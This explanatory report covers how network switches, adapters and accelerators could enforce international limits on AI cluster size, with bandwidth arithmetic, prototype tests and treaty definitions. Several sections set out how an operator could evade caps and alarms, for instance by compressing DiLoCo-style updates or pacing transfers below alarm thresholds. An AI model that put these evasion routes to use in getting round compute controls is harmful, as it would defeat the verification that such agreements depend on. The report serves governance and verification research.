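# Network switches and adapters as enforcement points for AI cluster-size limits

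## What is a cluster-size limit, and which parts of a data center could enforce it?

A cluster-size limit caps how many accelerators, or how much computing power, an operator may connect with fast links. Accelerators are chips for AI computation, such as NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs, and a cluster is a set of them that work together over a network. Researchers have proposed such limits as one term of an international agreement to slow or halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. No such agreement exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that the international proposals were still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage.

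Any scheme to enforce a cluster-size limit involves an operator, which runs the data center (many papers call it the prover), and a verifier, which checks that the operator complies. The verifier could send inspectors to count machines. Engineers could also build the limit into the accelerators, or into the network adapters, switches and optical modules that connect them. Most designs for such equipment are still proposals or small prototypes.

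### Why the size of a cluster matters

The case for a limit rests on the difference between training and inference, two uses of the same chips. A model learns from large datasets during training, and the finished model is then used on new data during inference. Training is often the most compute-intensive part of building a model, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress.

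A large training run uses many accelerators because a single chip would take too long. In the simplest arrangement, each small group of accelerators holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. From that share it computes a gradient, a list of small corrections to the model's parameters (its internal numbers). The groups must average their gradients before the next step to keep their copies identical. A gradient has about one entry per parameter, which for a frontier model means hundreds of billions or more, and the exchange repeats at every step. If the links between groups are slow, the accelerators spend most of their time waiting.

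During inference, a big model may need several accelerators to hold it, and those need fast links to one another. But unlike groups of accelerators training a model together, copies of a model answering different users have almost nothing to exchange. A rule that slows the links between small groups but not within them should therefore hurt large-scale training much more than inference.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) adds a practical reason. Its draft treaty relies on the fact that frontier AI development takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which governments can hope to find and control. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors a halt to frontier AI development. One weakness of the argument is that slow links make training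 across many small groups of chips inefficient but not impossible, and methods that exchange gradients less often reduce that inefficiency.

### From one accelerator to another rack

The limits a part could enforce depend on which traffic passes through it. Cisco (2025), a maker of network equipment, describes the clusters in its own data centers in enough detail to trace a gradient's path. One cluster has 256 NVIDIA H100 accelerators, eight in each of 32 servers.

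On the first leg, the eight accelerators in a server add up their gradients over the scale-up network, the fastest links in the building, which NVIDIA calls NVLink. A rule in the accelerator could cover this traffic, since the chip handles everything it sends and receives. The adapters and Ethernet switches further out never carry it, because it stays inside the server. In newer products, the scale-up network connects a whole rack or more, and some of these units already exceed the limit in MIRI's draft.

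The sum then travels to other servers through a network adapter (NIC), the card that connects a server to the scale-out network, which is usually Ethernet or InfiniBand. Some adapters, called data processing units (DPUs), have their own processors and can apply rules independently of the server. Each of Cisco's servers has eight 400 Gbit/s ports for accelerator traffic. An adapter handles only traffic that enters or leaves the server through its own ports, not traffic that stays on NVLink.

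At the port, an optical transceiver turns the electrical signal into light, which travels through a fiber. Short links may use copper instead, which is cheaper up to about 3 to 5 meters, according to *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by nacicankaya. A transceiver carries the bits of one link and does not help choose where they go.

The fiber ends at a switch, a device that forwards data among many links. Cisco's switches have 64 ports. Eight "leaf" switches connect to the servers, and four "spine" switches connect the leaves to one another. Cisco connected port 1 of every server to the first leaf, port 2 of every server to the second, and so on, rather than giving each rack its own leaf. Each leaf therefore handles the traffic from one port on each of the 32 servers. If the gradient goes from port 3 of one server to port 3 of a server in another rack,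 it crosses only one leaf switch. Traffic passes through a spine only when it travels between different leaves.

Cisco reports that its jobs fit inside one block of 256 accelerators and that their traffic mostly stays off the spine switches. A limit enforced only in those switches would therefore have had little effect on a job of that size, which is 16 times what MIRI's draft would allow outside monitored facilities. In general, a device at one level of the network captures traffic at that level and traffic on its way higher up, but can miss traffic that stays below it, as nacicankaya says of monitoring equipment.

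As a verifier moves outward from the chip, there are eventually far fewer devices to watch, but a growing share of traffic never reaches them. Cisco's 256-accelerator cluster has 256 adapter ports for accelerator traffic, and the parts list for the same network includes 768 transceivers, 512 fiber cables and 12 switches.

The traffic described so far is east-west, meaning it runs between machines inside the data center. North-south traffic runs between the data center and the outside world, such as users' requests, the model's answers, and administrators' logins. Each of Cisco's servers has four more ports, two for storage and two for outside access. Cisco first built separate networks for these two uses and later merged them, while other operators divide their networks differently. A limit has to cover these routes too, because a gradient can travel over a storage network.

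Operators and verifiers can also add equipment to an existing link. A traffic shaper keeps the data rate below a set limit. A network tap copies or records the traffic for later checking without changing the data rate.

### A count, a partner list or a cap

The simplest cluster-size limit caps the number of accelerators, or the total computing power, connected by fast links. Such a cap is easy to write into a treaty but hard to build into a device, because an accelerator connects only to its neighbors and a switch only to the equipment on its ports. Neither can determine on its own how far the network extends beyond those connections. That information has to come from records, inspections or signed reports from many devices at once.

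A partner list limits cluster size without counting devices. Each accelerator may form fast links only with specific devices that an authority has approved beforehand, as in the Fixed Set proposal. Each link can then be checked locally, provided that every device can prove its identity.

A bandwidth cap need not depend on which devices are communicating. The operator divides the data center into pods, which are groups of accelerators with fast links to each other and only slow links to the outside. The cap limits how much data per second can cross a pod's edge. There can be any number of pods, and each can exchange data with any other, but only slowly. The cap is difficult to enforce because it must cover the combined traffic on all routes out of the pod, and a single overlooked cable can defeat it.

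These forms can be combined. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, asked the public for technical ways to make advanced chips safe to export. Its example was a product containing up to a set number of accelerators, for example 256, along with their processors and network cards. Links within the set would be fast, but data crossing its boundary would be limited to 1 GB/s in at least one direction. To keep other devices from joining the set, each device might present a cryptographic signature to the others, with the private keys stored in tamperproof silicon.

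One gigabyte per second is 8 Gbit/s, a fiftieth of what a single accelerator port carries in Cisco's cluster. The cluster's 256 accelerator ports carry 102,400 Gbit/s in total. A cap in one direction might be enough because averaging gradients requires both sending and receiving. BIS asked for proposals that would be hard to circumvent, with estimates of their cost and timing. Its example was meant to prompt comment and was not binding.

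### How rules have defined a cluster

Governments and treaty drafters have already written legal definitions of a cluster, and each definition uses the network. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report large clusters to the US government, including their location and total computing power. A proposed Commerce Department rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have made the reports quarterly and revised the definition. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The MIRI draft goes further than reporting and would allow clusters above its threshold only in facilities under international monitoring.

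| Text | Size of cluster | Network condition | Single site required? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, draft treaty | Over 16 H100-equivalents, or over 1,280 GB of accelerator memory | Over 25 Gbit/s in total between hosts; shared location or joint work also suffices | No | Only in monitored facilities |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^20 operations per second | Over 100 Gbit/s | Yes | Duty to report |
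| Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | Over 10^20 operations per second | Over 300 Gbit/s | No | Quarterly notification |

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one NVIDIA H100, which Scher and colleagues set at 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. At that rate, the executive order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second equals about 101,000 H100s, or about 6,300 times MIRI's limit. The order named no number format. In an 8-bit format, where an H100 runs about twice as fast, half as many chips would reach the threshold. The two texts had different purposes. In 2024 the Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, while MIRI wants to cover any cluster bigger than two ordinary eight-accelerator servers.

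The definitions differ in how they combine their conditions as well as in their numbers. The executive order covered only machines that were in one data center, were connected by links of over 100 Gbit/s, and together had the full computing power. The machines could be "transitively connected", so if A had a fast link to B, and B to C, all three belonged to the same cluster even without a direct link from A to C. An operator could have avoided the definition by slowing the links between halves of a data center or by splitting the machines between two sites.

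Neither move works under MIRI's draft, where meeting any one of the three network conditions is enough. Three eight-way H100 servers in the same building count as a cluster even if no cable joins them, so a bandwidth cap at the edge of each pod would not take a large data center out of the draft's reach. The draft uses the 25 Gbit/s figure to cover machines in separate places. A treaty that relied on hardware caps would need a definition closer to the executive order's, in which slow links divide one cluster into several.

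MIRI's staff chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links between AI machines and faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The 16-accelerator limit follows from the draft's other limits, which prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring above 10^22. Sixteen H100s at half their peak 8-bit speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, according to the notes in If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*. Such a set cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so few hobbyists would own one by accident. The same notes acknowledge that the limit is hard to police. By their assessment, sites with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and those with 10,000 probably would be too, but it is unclear whether sites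 with 1,000 would be, and those with fewer than 100 would be difficult to find.

### Preventing a violation and detecting one

A limit can work by making a violation physically impossible or by making it likely that somebody will notice. A traffic shaper can prevent violations by throttling a pod's outside links, while a network tap on the same links only detects them, since the forbidden traffic still flows. Many parts could do either. For example, a switch could refuse a fast link to an unapproved machine, or allow the link and issue an attestation, which is a signed statement by a device about its identity, software or settings.

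Either way, the parties need some assurance that the others are complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a substantial risk that some states will see a strategic advantage in cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) uses the term *verifiability* for the extent to which states can determine whether others comply.

MIRI's draft shows that a rule can prohibit much more than anyone can enforce. Its definition always covered chips "networked to perform workloads together", whatever the speed of the connection. But an evader could have spread thousands of accelerators over many small sites, each below the size limit, and trained a model over the internet. An inspector who found one site would have seen a legal number of chips, and the owner could have denied that it was part of a larger cluster. MIRI therefore added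 the memory condition to the definition. In its simulations, which extrapolate from published experiments to larger scales, this change nearly doubles the cost of evasion and forces the evader to run five times as many sites. The condition doesn't physically prevent evasion, but it gives whistleblowers, inspectors and intelligence agencies more to find.

Prevention depends entirely on the device. If an operator secretly disables a shaper and no one inspects it, the limit is gone and the verifier doesn't know. For this reason, Ansari argues that hardware for a treaty should aim to be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves traces, rather than absolutely tamper-proof against a state, and compares this approach to the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

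However, detection has to come before the run finishes. Under the same assumptions that have 16 H100s taking two years to reach 10^24 operations, Cisco's 256 would take about 46 days and a hidden cluster of 1,000 would take about 12 days. A verifier who collects the records once a month might not learn of the 12-day run until it had finished.

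## How low must a bandwidth cap be to stop large-scale training?

A bandwidth cap must be higher than the data rate inference needs and lower than the rate training needs. Conventional training needs about 100,000 times the data rate of inference, which leaves plenty of room for a cap. Training methods designed for slow links greatly narrow this gap. The cap needed to stop them depends on how many accelerators share it and how much the operator can compress its updates.

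### The arithmetic for a 671-billion-parameter model

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates both rates for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters. Aaron Scher of MIRI, who co-authored the draft treaty, supervised the project.

For training, they assumed that each unit of accelerators holds a full copy of the model and that the copies average their gradients after every step. At two bytes per entry, the gradients total 1.34 TB. Each unit must send that much and receive the same amount. If a step takes 10 seconds, each unit's traffic averages about 270 GB/s, counting both directions.

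The inference estimate is for a unit of 72 GPUs, each processing 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. This rate is near the top of what current hardware achieves with this model. At two bytes per token, the unit needs about 1.4 MB/s of bandwidth.

The step time has little effect on the result. With a 60-second step, training would still need about 30,000 times as much bandwidth as inference. The result depends much more on the assumptions that operators don't compress gradients and that they exchange them at every step, because an operator can compress gradients by a factor of 100 or exchange them 100 times less often. The inference figure covers only text and excludes the bandwidth used to load the model.

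*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes the same comparison for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in pods of 128 H100s. Training needs 131 GB/s in each direction and inference needs 85 KB/s. The inference figure is a seventeenth of the DeepSeek one, even though the pod is larger, mainly because it assumes about 310 tokens per second per GPU. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, estimates that inference needs about 20 KB/s for a rack of 100 H100-equivalents, based on Google's total traffic of 480 trillion tokens a month.

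These estimates of how much bandwidth inference needs span a factor of 70. Some of the spread comes from the difference between average use and full load, and some comes from improvements in how models are served, so a cap that suited an older system could throttle a newer one.

### A test on four accelerators

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also built a prototype with two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each server had two NVIDIA A100 GPUs, and a single 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link connected the servers. A small program on each server read the network counters and sent them to a database every 15 seconds.

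The training jobs fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and a 3.7-billion-parameter version of Mixtral, across both servers. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB/s. Text inference with Llama 2 70B produced about 10 KB/s. An image generator handling one request every two seconds peaked near 700 KB/s. A video generator sent less, because each five-second clip takes so much computation that transfers are infrequent.

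Based on these results, they chose a threshold of 1 MB/s, for use as either an alarm or a hard cap, and added a second alarm for more than 2 GB of traffic in an hour. The hourly alarm is stricter, since steady traffic at 1 MB/s would trigger it after 33 minutes.

The image result partly addresses the warning in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a cap might rule out images and video. But that result comes from servers with only two GPUs each. If 36 such servers formed a 72-GPU pod and their peaks coincided, image traffic would reach 25 MB/s, far above a 1 MB/s cap on the pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their thresholds as specific to their models and cluster, and recommend fitting the limit to each cluster's workload.

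The training jobs were also easy to tell apart from inference. They used fully sharded data parallelism, in which no GPU keeps the whole model and the servers fetch parameters from one another at every step. An operator trying to stay under a cap would choose an arrangement with less traffic.

The setup had other limits. It had no NVLink, and it couldn't show the traffic that production systems create when they spread inference over dozens of GPUs on many servers, as they often do. The program watched the main Ethernet card and the internal PCIe bus but not the management network. The rate alarm relied on 15-second samples, so an operator could transmit between samples until the hourly alarm went off. Above all, the monitoring software ran on machines the operator controls, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". The test therefore supports the claim that training and inference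 produce different traffic, but gives little evidence on whether a determined operator could hide the difference.

### Training with rare synchronization

The obvious way around a cap is to exchange updates less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method for this called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Each group of accelerators starts with the same model and trains alone on its own share of the data for a set number of steps, often between 30 and 500. It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The groups average these differences, known as pseudo-gradients, and update the shared model using an optimizer with momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates. The next round starts from the updated model.

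Running 500 local steps per round cuts total traffic about 500-fold compared with plain gradient averaging. The peak rate does not fall, because each exchange is just as large. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, divides the parameters into fragments and synchronizes them at different times while training continues. This reduces both total and peak traffic, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google.

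Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained Llama 3.1 8B with the original method and 500 local steps. Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The link went from carrying a continuous 2 GB/s to being idle except for occasional spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s. Those spikes easily triggered the alarm because they are more than 10,000 times the rate of text inference.

### An alarm for bursts and a cap that stops the run

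The DiLoCo test shows that an alarm detects an operator who doesn't try to spread out the bursts. The arithmetic gives less support to the separate claim that a hard cap would stop the same run.

Synchronizing an 8-billion-parameter model once, at two bytes per parameter, moves 16 GB in each direction. Under a 1 MB/s cap, that takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. It takes about 8.9 hours if the cap counts both directions together, or if the operator uses four bytes per parameter.

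For conventional training this is ruinous. The Llama training job in the prototype ran for 400 steps, and 400 exchanges of 16 GB would take 74 days. With DiLoCo, the effect depends on how much training happens between exchanges:

slowdown = 1 + D / (B × H × t)

Here D is the data per synchronization, B is the cap, H is the number of local steps and t is the time per step. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) cites a run in which groups of eight NVIDIA H200s trained an 8-billion-parameter model at about 9 seconds per step. At that speed, 500 local steps take 75 minutes. Adding 4.4 hours of transfer makes the run take about 4.6 times as long, which is a serious delay but doesn't stop anyone from training.

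An operator can also compress the updates. In SparseLoCo, the method Lidin and colleagues used, each group sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 entries. It rounds each value to 2 bits and uses another 12 bits to record its position. The total is about 0.22 bits per parameter, a 146th of the size of uncompressed 32-bit updates. The group stores whatever it left out and adds it to a later update. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* describes this technique, called error feedback, as a common remedy for the errors that compression introduces.

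For an 8-billion-parameter model, an update of this kind is about 219 MB and crosses a 1 MB/s link in under four minutes. Two groups of eight H200s that synchronized every 30 steps would take less than twice the normal time to train. Each group would send about 1.6 GB per hour, which is below the 2 GB alarm, and a transfer held to 1 MB/s would have no bursts to trigger the rate alarm. On paper, the prototype's settings would neither stop nor detect this run. A verifier who knew that a pod served only text could set the alarm much lower, since text inference in the prototype used a hundredth of the allowance.

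### Larger runs in 2026

The same methods now work on models larger than 8 billion parameters. Lidin and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet with up to 20 groups, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The groups trained for 20 minutes at a time and spent an average of 70 seconds communicating. The run processed 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to about 5 × 10^23 operations, half the amount at which MIRI's draft would prohibit a training run.

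The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B, which was trained in a conventional cluster on almost twice as much data. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, the new model scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Import AI, described the new model as about as good as one that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024. The run is strong evidence that the method works at this size, but frontier models are now far more capable than this one.

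Under a 1 MB/s cap, each group in this run would have needed 33 minutes to send its compressed update, which is about 2 GB for 72 billion parameters. Each group also downloaded the others' updates, which total about 37 GB with 20 groups and would have taken more than 10 hours. A central server outside the cap could avoid much of this downloading by averaging the updates first, though the average would be larger than a single update because each group keeps different entries.

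How low the cap must be depends more on a pod's computing power than on the size of the model. Doubling the parameters of a conventional "dense" model doubles the size of its updates, but each step also takes about twice as long, so the ratio of communication to computing time barely changes. But a faster pod reaches the next exchange sooner and spends more of its time waiting. At 40% of their peak speed, 128 H100s could do in about 100 seconds what takes one of these groups 20 minutes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a cap of 125 KB/s for a pod of that size. Sending one compressed update would then take 4.4 hours, making training over 150 times slower even if downloads took no time.

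The aim in that paper was a slowdown of about 100 times, so its cap would be low enough against the method as Lidin and colleagues ran it. If the operator raised the number of local steps from 30 to 500, the slowdown would be only about tenfold, but the model would probably be worse. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that, for a fixed amount of computation, DiLoCo's final performance declines as the number of groups or local steps grows. It is an open question how much quality an operator would lose by combining heavy compression with very rare exchanges at this scale, and the choice of cap depends on the answer.

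Rahman (2026) simulated a training run of 10^25 operations on groups of at most 16 H100-equivalents in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* The estimated hardware cost was $31 million with 100 Mbit/s of bandwidth per group and $2.8 billion with 10 Mbit/s (1.25 MB/s).

Google's method saves less bandwidth because it was designed mainly to keep training going when hardware fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. In experiments with models of up to 9 billion parameters, training with eight groups matched the quality of conventional training. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s (105 MB/s), compared with 198 Gbit/s for conventional training. Even the lower figure is about 100 times the prototype's cap.

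All these DiLoCo-type methods require each group to hold the entire model. *Orion-100B*, a post by Macrocosmos, which develops a rival method, points out that the smallest group's memory therefore limits the model's size. Training takes several times as much memory as inference, so a pod just large enough to serve a model may be too small to train it.

An operator could instead use pipeline parallelism, which splits one model across several pods. Each pod computes some of the layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. According to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, Macrocosmos trained a 100-billion-parameter model, too large to fit on one A100, on 48 separate A100s in five US data centers at about 65% of the speed of a centralized run.

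Those GPUs had ordinary internet connections, and training under a strict cap would be much slower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a model that passes 5,000 16-bit numbers per token from one pod to the next. A 125 KB/s link could carry 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression raised that rate a hundredfold, training would run about 2,000 times slower than Llama's 2.6 million tokens per second. Low caps therefore work best against models too large for one pod.

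Such a low cap would also restrict inference. At two bytes per token, 125 KB/s allows 128 GPUs to process about 490 tokens per second each, compared with the 10,000 that Sarbakysh and Moskvin assumed. Compressing the text to one bit per token would raise that limit to about 7,800, and they think compression could get below one bit. A strict cap may therefore be practical for text, but only if operators redesign how requests and answers enter and leave the pod.

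### Training that hardly crosses the boundary

Some kinds of training need so little outside traffic that a lower cap hardly affects them.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Producing the answers is ordinary inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that an operator could produce answers on the 95% of its accelerators that are under verification and compute the updates on the other 5% in secret facilities. If the training fits in a single pod, the operator may not need the secret facilities, because that pod could compute the updates for all the others.

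The pods that produce answers need the new parameters after each update. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a run across distant sites in which sending a 62 GB model with 32 billion parameters took 14 minutes per round on average. At 1 MB/s it would take 17 hours. However, most changes in a round are too small to alter a parameter after rounding to 16 bits, so the operator can send only the parameters that changed. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that this cuts traffic by a factor of about 100 and reproduces the new model exactly. The 62 GB would shrink to about 620 MB, which would take 10 minutes to send at 1 MB/s or 83 minutes at 125 KB/s.

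According to the Alignment Forum post, a delay of a few hours between updates is tolerable. If so, a bandwidth cap alone would do little to slow reinforcement learning on a model that already exists. The post is based on about a week's research rather than an experiment. In its scenario, the operator must also get the answers past inspectors who check a sample of outputs, an obstacle that would not exist under a cap without such checks.

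Synthetic data raises a similar problem. If developers came to use most of their computing power to generate training text, most of the work would be inference, which the cap would not restrict.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also reduces traffic, because the operator freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. If the added set were 0.5% of the size of an 8-billion-parameter model, one uncompressed exchange would be 80 MB and take 80 seconds at 1 MB/s. Developers mostly use LoRA to adapt finished models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list LoRA and reinforcement learning among the methods that future tests should cover.

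Finally, a cap has no effect on training that stays within one pod. A pod of 128 H100s could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about three months, an eighth of the time that 16 H100s would need. The limit on training therefore depends as much on pod size as on the cap. Smaller pods would close this gap, but they make inference with large models less efficient or impossible. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, does not fit on a server with eight H100s at 16-bit precision.

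### Loading the model

Loading a large model under the cap would take so long that even a compliant operator has to exceed it before serving users. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 GB at 16-bit precision, and loading it into a pod would take 75 days at 125 KB/s or more than nine days at 1 MB/s. Loading the model also exceeded the threshold in the prototype.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a physical switch that would open a fast connection periodically, for example every 48 hours. That could be often enough for an evader to merge models trained on separate servers. The Alignment Forum post cites work in which developers trained separate models for about 10,000 H100-hours each before merging them, which for a server with 100 GPUs means one exchange about every four days. Those models specialized in different subjects, so the result may not carry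 over to a single general model, but it is still a reason to restrict what traffic the fast connection can carry.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a narrower exception. The operator would first place the model on a server that the verifier trusts, and the server would pass it to the pod only after a check confirmed that the agreement allows the model. Loading also only moves data into the pod, so the fast path could be limited to inbound traffic. The cap would still apply to pseudo-gradients leaving the pod.

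### Per chip, per server or per pod

The effect of a cap such as 1 MB/s depends on whether it applies to each accelerator, each server or the whole pod. Suppose a pod has 72 accelerators in nine servers of eight, and an operator wants to send the 16 GB update of an 8-billion-parameter model. Each accelerator can hold a slice of the update, and they can send their slices in parallel. If the cap is 1 MB/s per accelerator, the pod can send 72 MB/s and finishes in under four minutes. If it is 1 MB/s per server, the pod can send 9 MB/s and takes half an hour. If it is 1 MB/s for the whole pod, the transfer takes 4.4 hours.

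A cap on each port has the same problem. Each server in Cisco's 256-accelerator cluster has eight ports for accelerator traffic and four others, so a cap of 1 MB/s per port would allow each server 12 MB/s.

The published caps look very different when divided by the number of accelerators that share them. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, for example, proposes allowing 1 Gbit/s for each 72-GPU pod, or about 14 Mbit/s per GPU.

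| Proposal | Accelerators behind the cap | Cap | Share per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS example, 2023 | 256 | 1 GB/s | 3.9 MB/s |
| Lucid Computing | 72 | 125 MB/s | 1.7 MB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, prototype | 2 | 1 MB/s | 500 KB/s |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 128 | 125 KB/s | 1 KB/s |
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | About 100 | 100 KB/s | 1 KB/s |

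The prototype's cap is eight times the one in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but it allows about 500 times as much bandwidth per accelerator. A 72-GPU pod built from 36 of the prototype's servers, each capped at 1 MB/s, could exchange data with the outside at 36 MB/s.

A low cap on each accelerator or server would also severely slow inference with any model that spans several of them, unless the rule exempted traffic within the pod. That exemption would require a device that can distinguish traffic within the pod from traffic leaving it. A single cap at the pod's edge would avoid the need for such a device, but it would have to cover every route out.

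The period over which a device averages the rate also matters. A limit of 1 MB/s averaged over an hour allows 3.6 GB in one burst, enough for the whole compressed update of the 72-billion-parameter model. If the device enforced the limit every second, the same update would take 33 minutes.

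## How would a limit inside the accelerator work?

An accelerator with a built-in limit would check the identity of each device that connects to it and give fast links only to approved ones. It could then slow traffic leaving a pod without slowing traffic inside it. Current accelerators have fast links and some of the necessary security circuits, but designs for enforcing a limit are still only proposals.

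### Fixed Set

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, described Fixed Set in a working paper in January 2024. It gives accelerators on a preapproved list fast links to one another and only slow links to everything else.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a pod could resist tampering. Each chip would rely on a hardware root of trust, a protected circuit that holds secret keys and helps confirm that nobody has altered the device. A chip would stop working if it detected changed firmware (the low-level code that runs it) or an extra chip in the pod.

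Chips can prove their identities with public-key cryptography. Each chip has a private key that never leaves it and a matching public key that other devices know. When chip B requests a fast link, chip A can send it a random number. B signs the number with its private key, and A checks the signature against B's public key. An impostor that has only copied B's serial number cannot produce the signature. Under Fixed Set, A would accept only the public keys on its list.

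To keep the other links slow, the chip also has to measure its own traffic. NVIDIA's H100 already counts the data crossing its NVLink and PCIe connections, according to Ansari. (PCIe connects the accelerator to the server's main processor and network adapters.) A designer could add logic that enforces a maximum, but NVIDIA built these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari compares three designs for metering inside a chip and considers this one the weakest against an operator who tries to cheat.

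### The 1 GB/s proposal

In its October 2023 request, BIS applied a similar idea to export controls, using the example of up to 256 accelerators behind a 1 GB/s cap. BIS was considering an exemption for products with such a limit, and asked how much demand there would be for them. Buyers could have trained small and medium-sized models, but not the large ones that worried the US government. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the same regulation removed "interconnect bandwidth" from the technical tests for which chips the controls covered. The proposed exemption would have made bandwidth relevant again.

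A cap of 1 GB/s would still severely slow conventional training across pods. The 1.34 TB of gradients for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take 22 minutes to leave a pod, compared with 10 seconds for a training step. But the compressed update for the 72-billion-parameter model that Lidin and colleagues trained is about 2 GB, which would take about two seconds to send. A pod of 256 H100s would need roughly 50 seconds of computing between such updates, so the cap would hardly slow this kind of training.

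*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) raises the same doubt about interconnect limits in general. It recommends using them only alongside measures that track or limit total computing power.

The idea has stayed in US export policy discussions. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets and bandwidth limits among the features that could make chips safer to export. In March 2026, Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters on a draft US rule that could have required a license even for installations of fewer than 1,000 chips. An exemption would have required the exporter to monitor the chips and the buyer to use software that prevented the chips from forming a cluster. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

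Software would be quicker to introduce than new chips, but the buyer controls the machines it runs on. O'Gara and colleagues note that cluster-management programs already give cooperative operators detailed information about their networks. It is unclear whether such programs could enforce a limit that uncooperative operators could not easily bypass.

### Limiting partners and limiting clusters

O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable limit as an alternative to Fixed Set. Each chip checks the identities of its partners and connects to no more than a set number of them. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can change that number. The chips check the number periodically and cut links if it has fallen. This would let the regulator adjust the limit for each owner, but it also creates a new vulnerability, since attackers could send the chips false instructions to raise the limit.

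Limiting how many partners each chip can have does not necessarily limit the size of the cluster. Google's TPUs, for example, connect in a grid, where each chip needs direct links only to its neighbors. The grid can grow without giving any chip more neighbors, and data can still travel across it by passing from chip to chip. Fixed Set avoids this problem if every member has the same list. If the list is A, B and C, each chip can connect only to the other two, so the group cannot add a fourth.

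An adjustable limit needs some other way to count the whole network. One option is to require permission for the encryption keys that let accelerators read one another's data.

### Encrypted cluster formation

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called FlexHEG. Each accelerator, or a small group of them, would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor". This processor would sit between the accelerator and the outside world, where it could inspect and encrypt traffic and apply rules. A maximum cluster size is one of the simpler rules it could enforce.

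Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of the report, set out a procedure for forming a cluster:

1. The operator declares which devices need to send data to which others, using a unique ID for each device.
2. Each guarantee processor reads this network graph and lists the devices to which it must send data.
3. It asks an outside approval service for permission. If the service agrees, it returns a certificate and the public keys of the listed devices. It can also set a time limit or a bandwidth cap.
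4. Each guarantee processor generates a random session key, which it will use to encrypt everything its accelerator sends. The encryption method, AES-GCM, also lets recipients detect altered data.
5. The processor encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients recover the session key with their private keys. They can also check that they have permission to communicate with the sender.
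7. They load the approved session keys into their decryption circuits and can then read the incoming data.

The procedure uses public-key cryptography only to set up the connections. It encrypts the traffic with session keys, because public-key cryptography would be too slow.

Suppose the limit is 16 accelerators and an operator wants to connect 32. The approval service counts the IDs in the declared network and refuses. The operator then declares two separate clusters of 16, and the service approves both. If the operator secretly runs a cable between them, accelerators in each cluster receive data from the other but can't decrypt it, because they don't have the senders' session keys.

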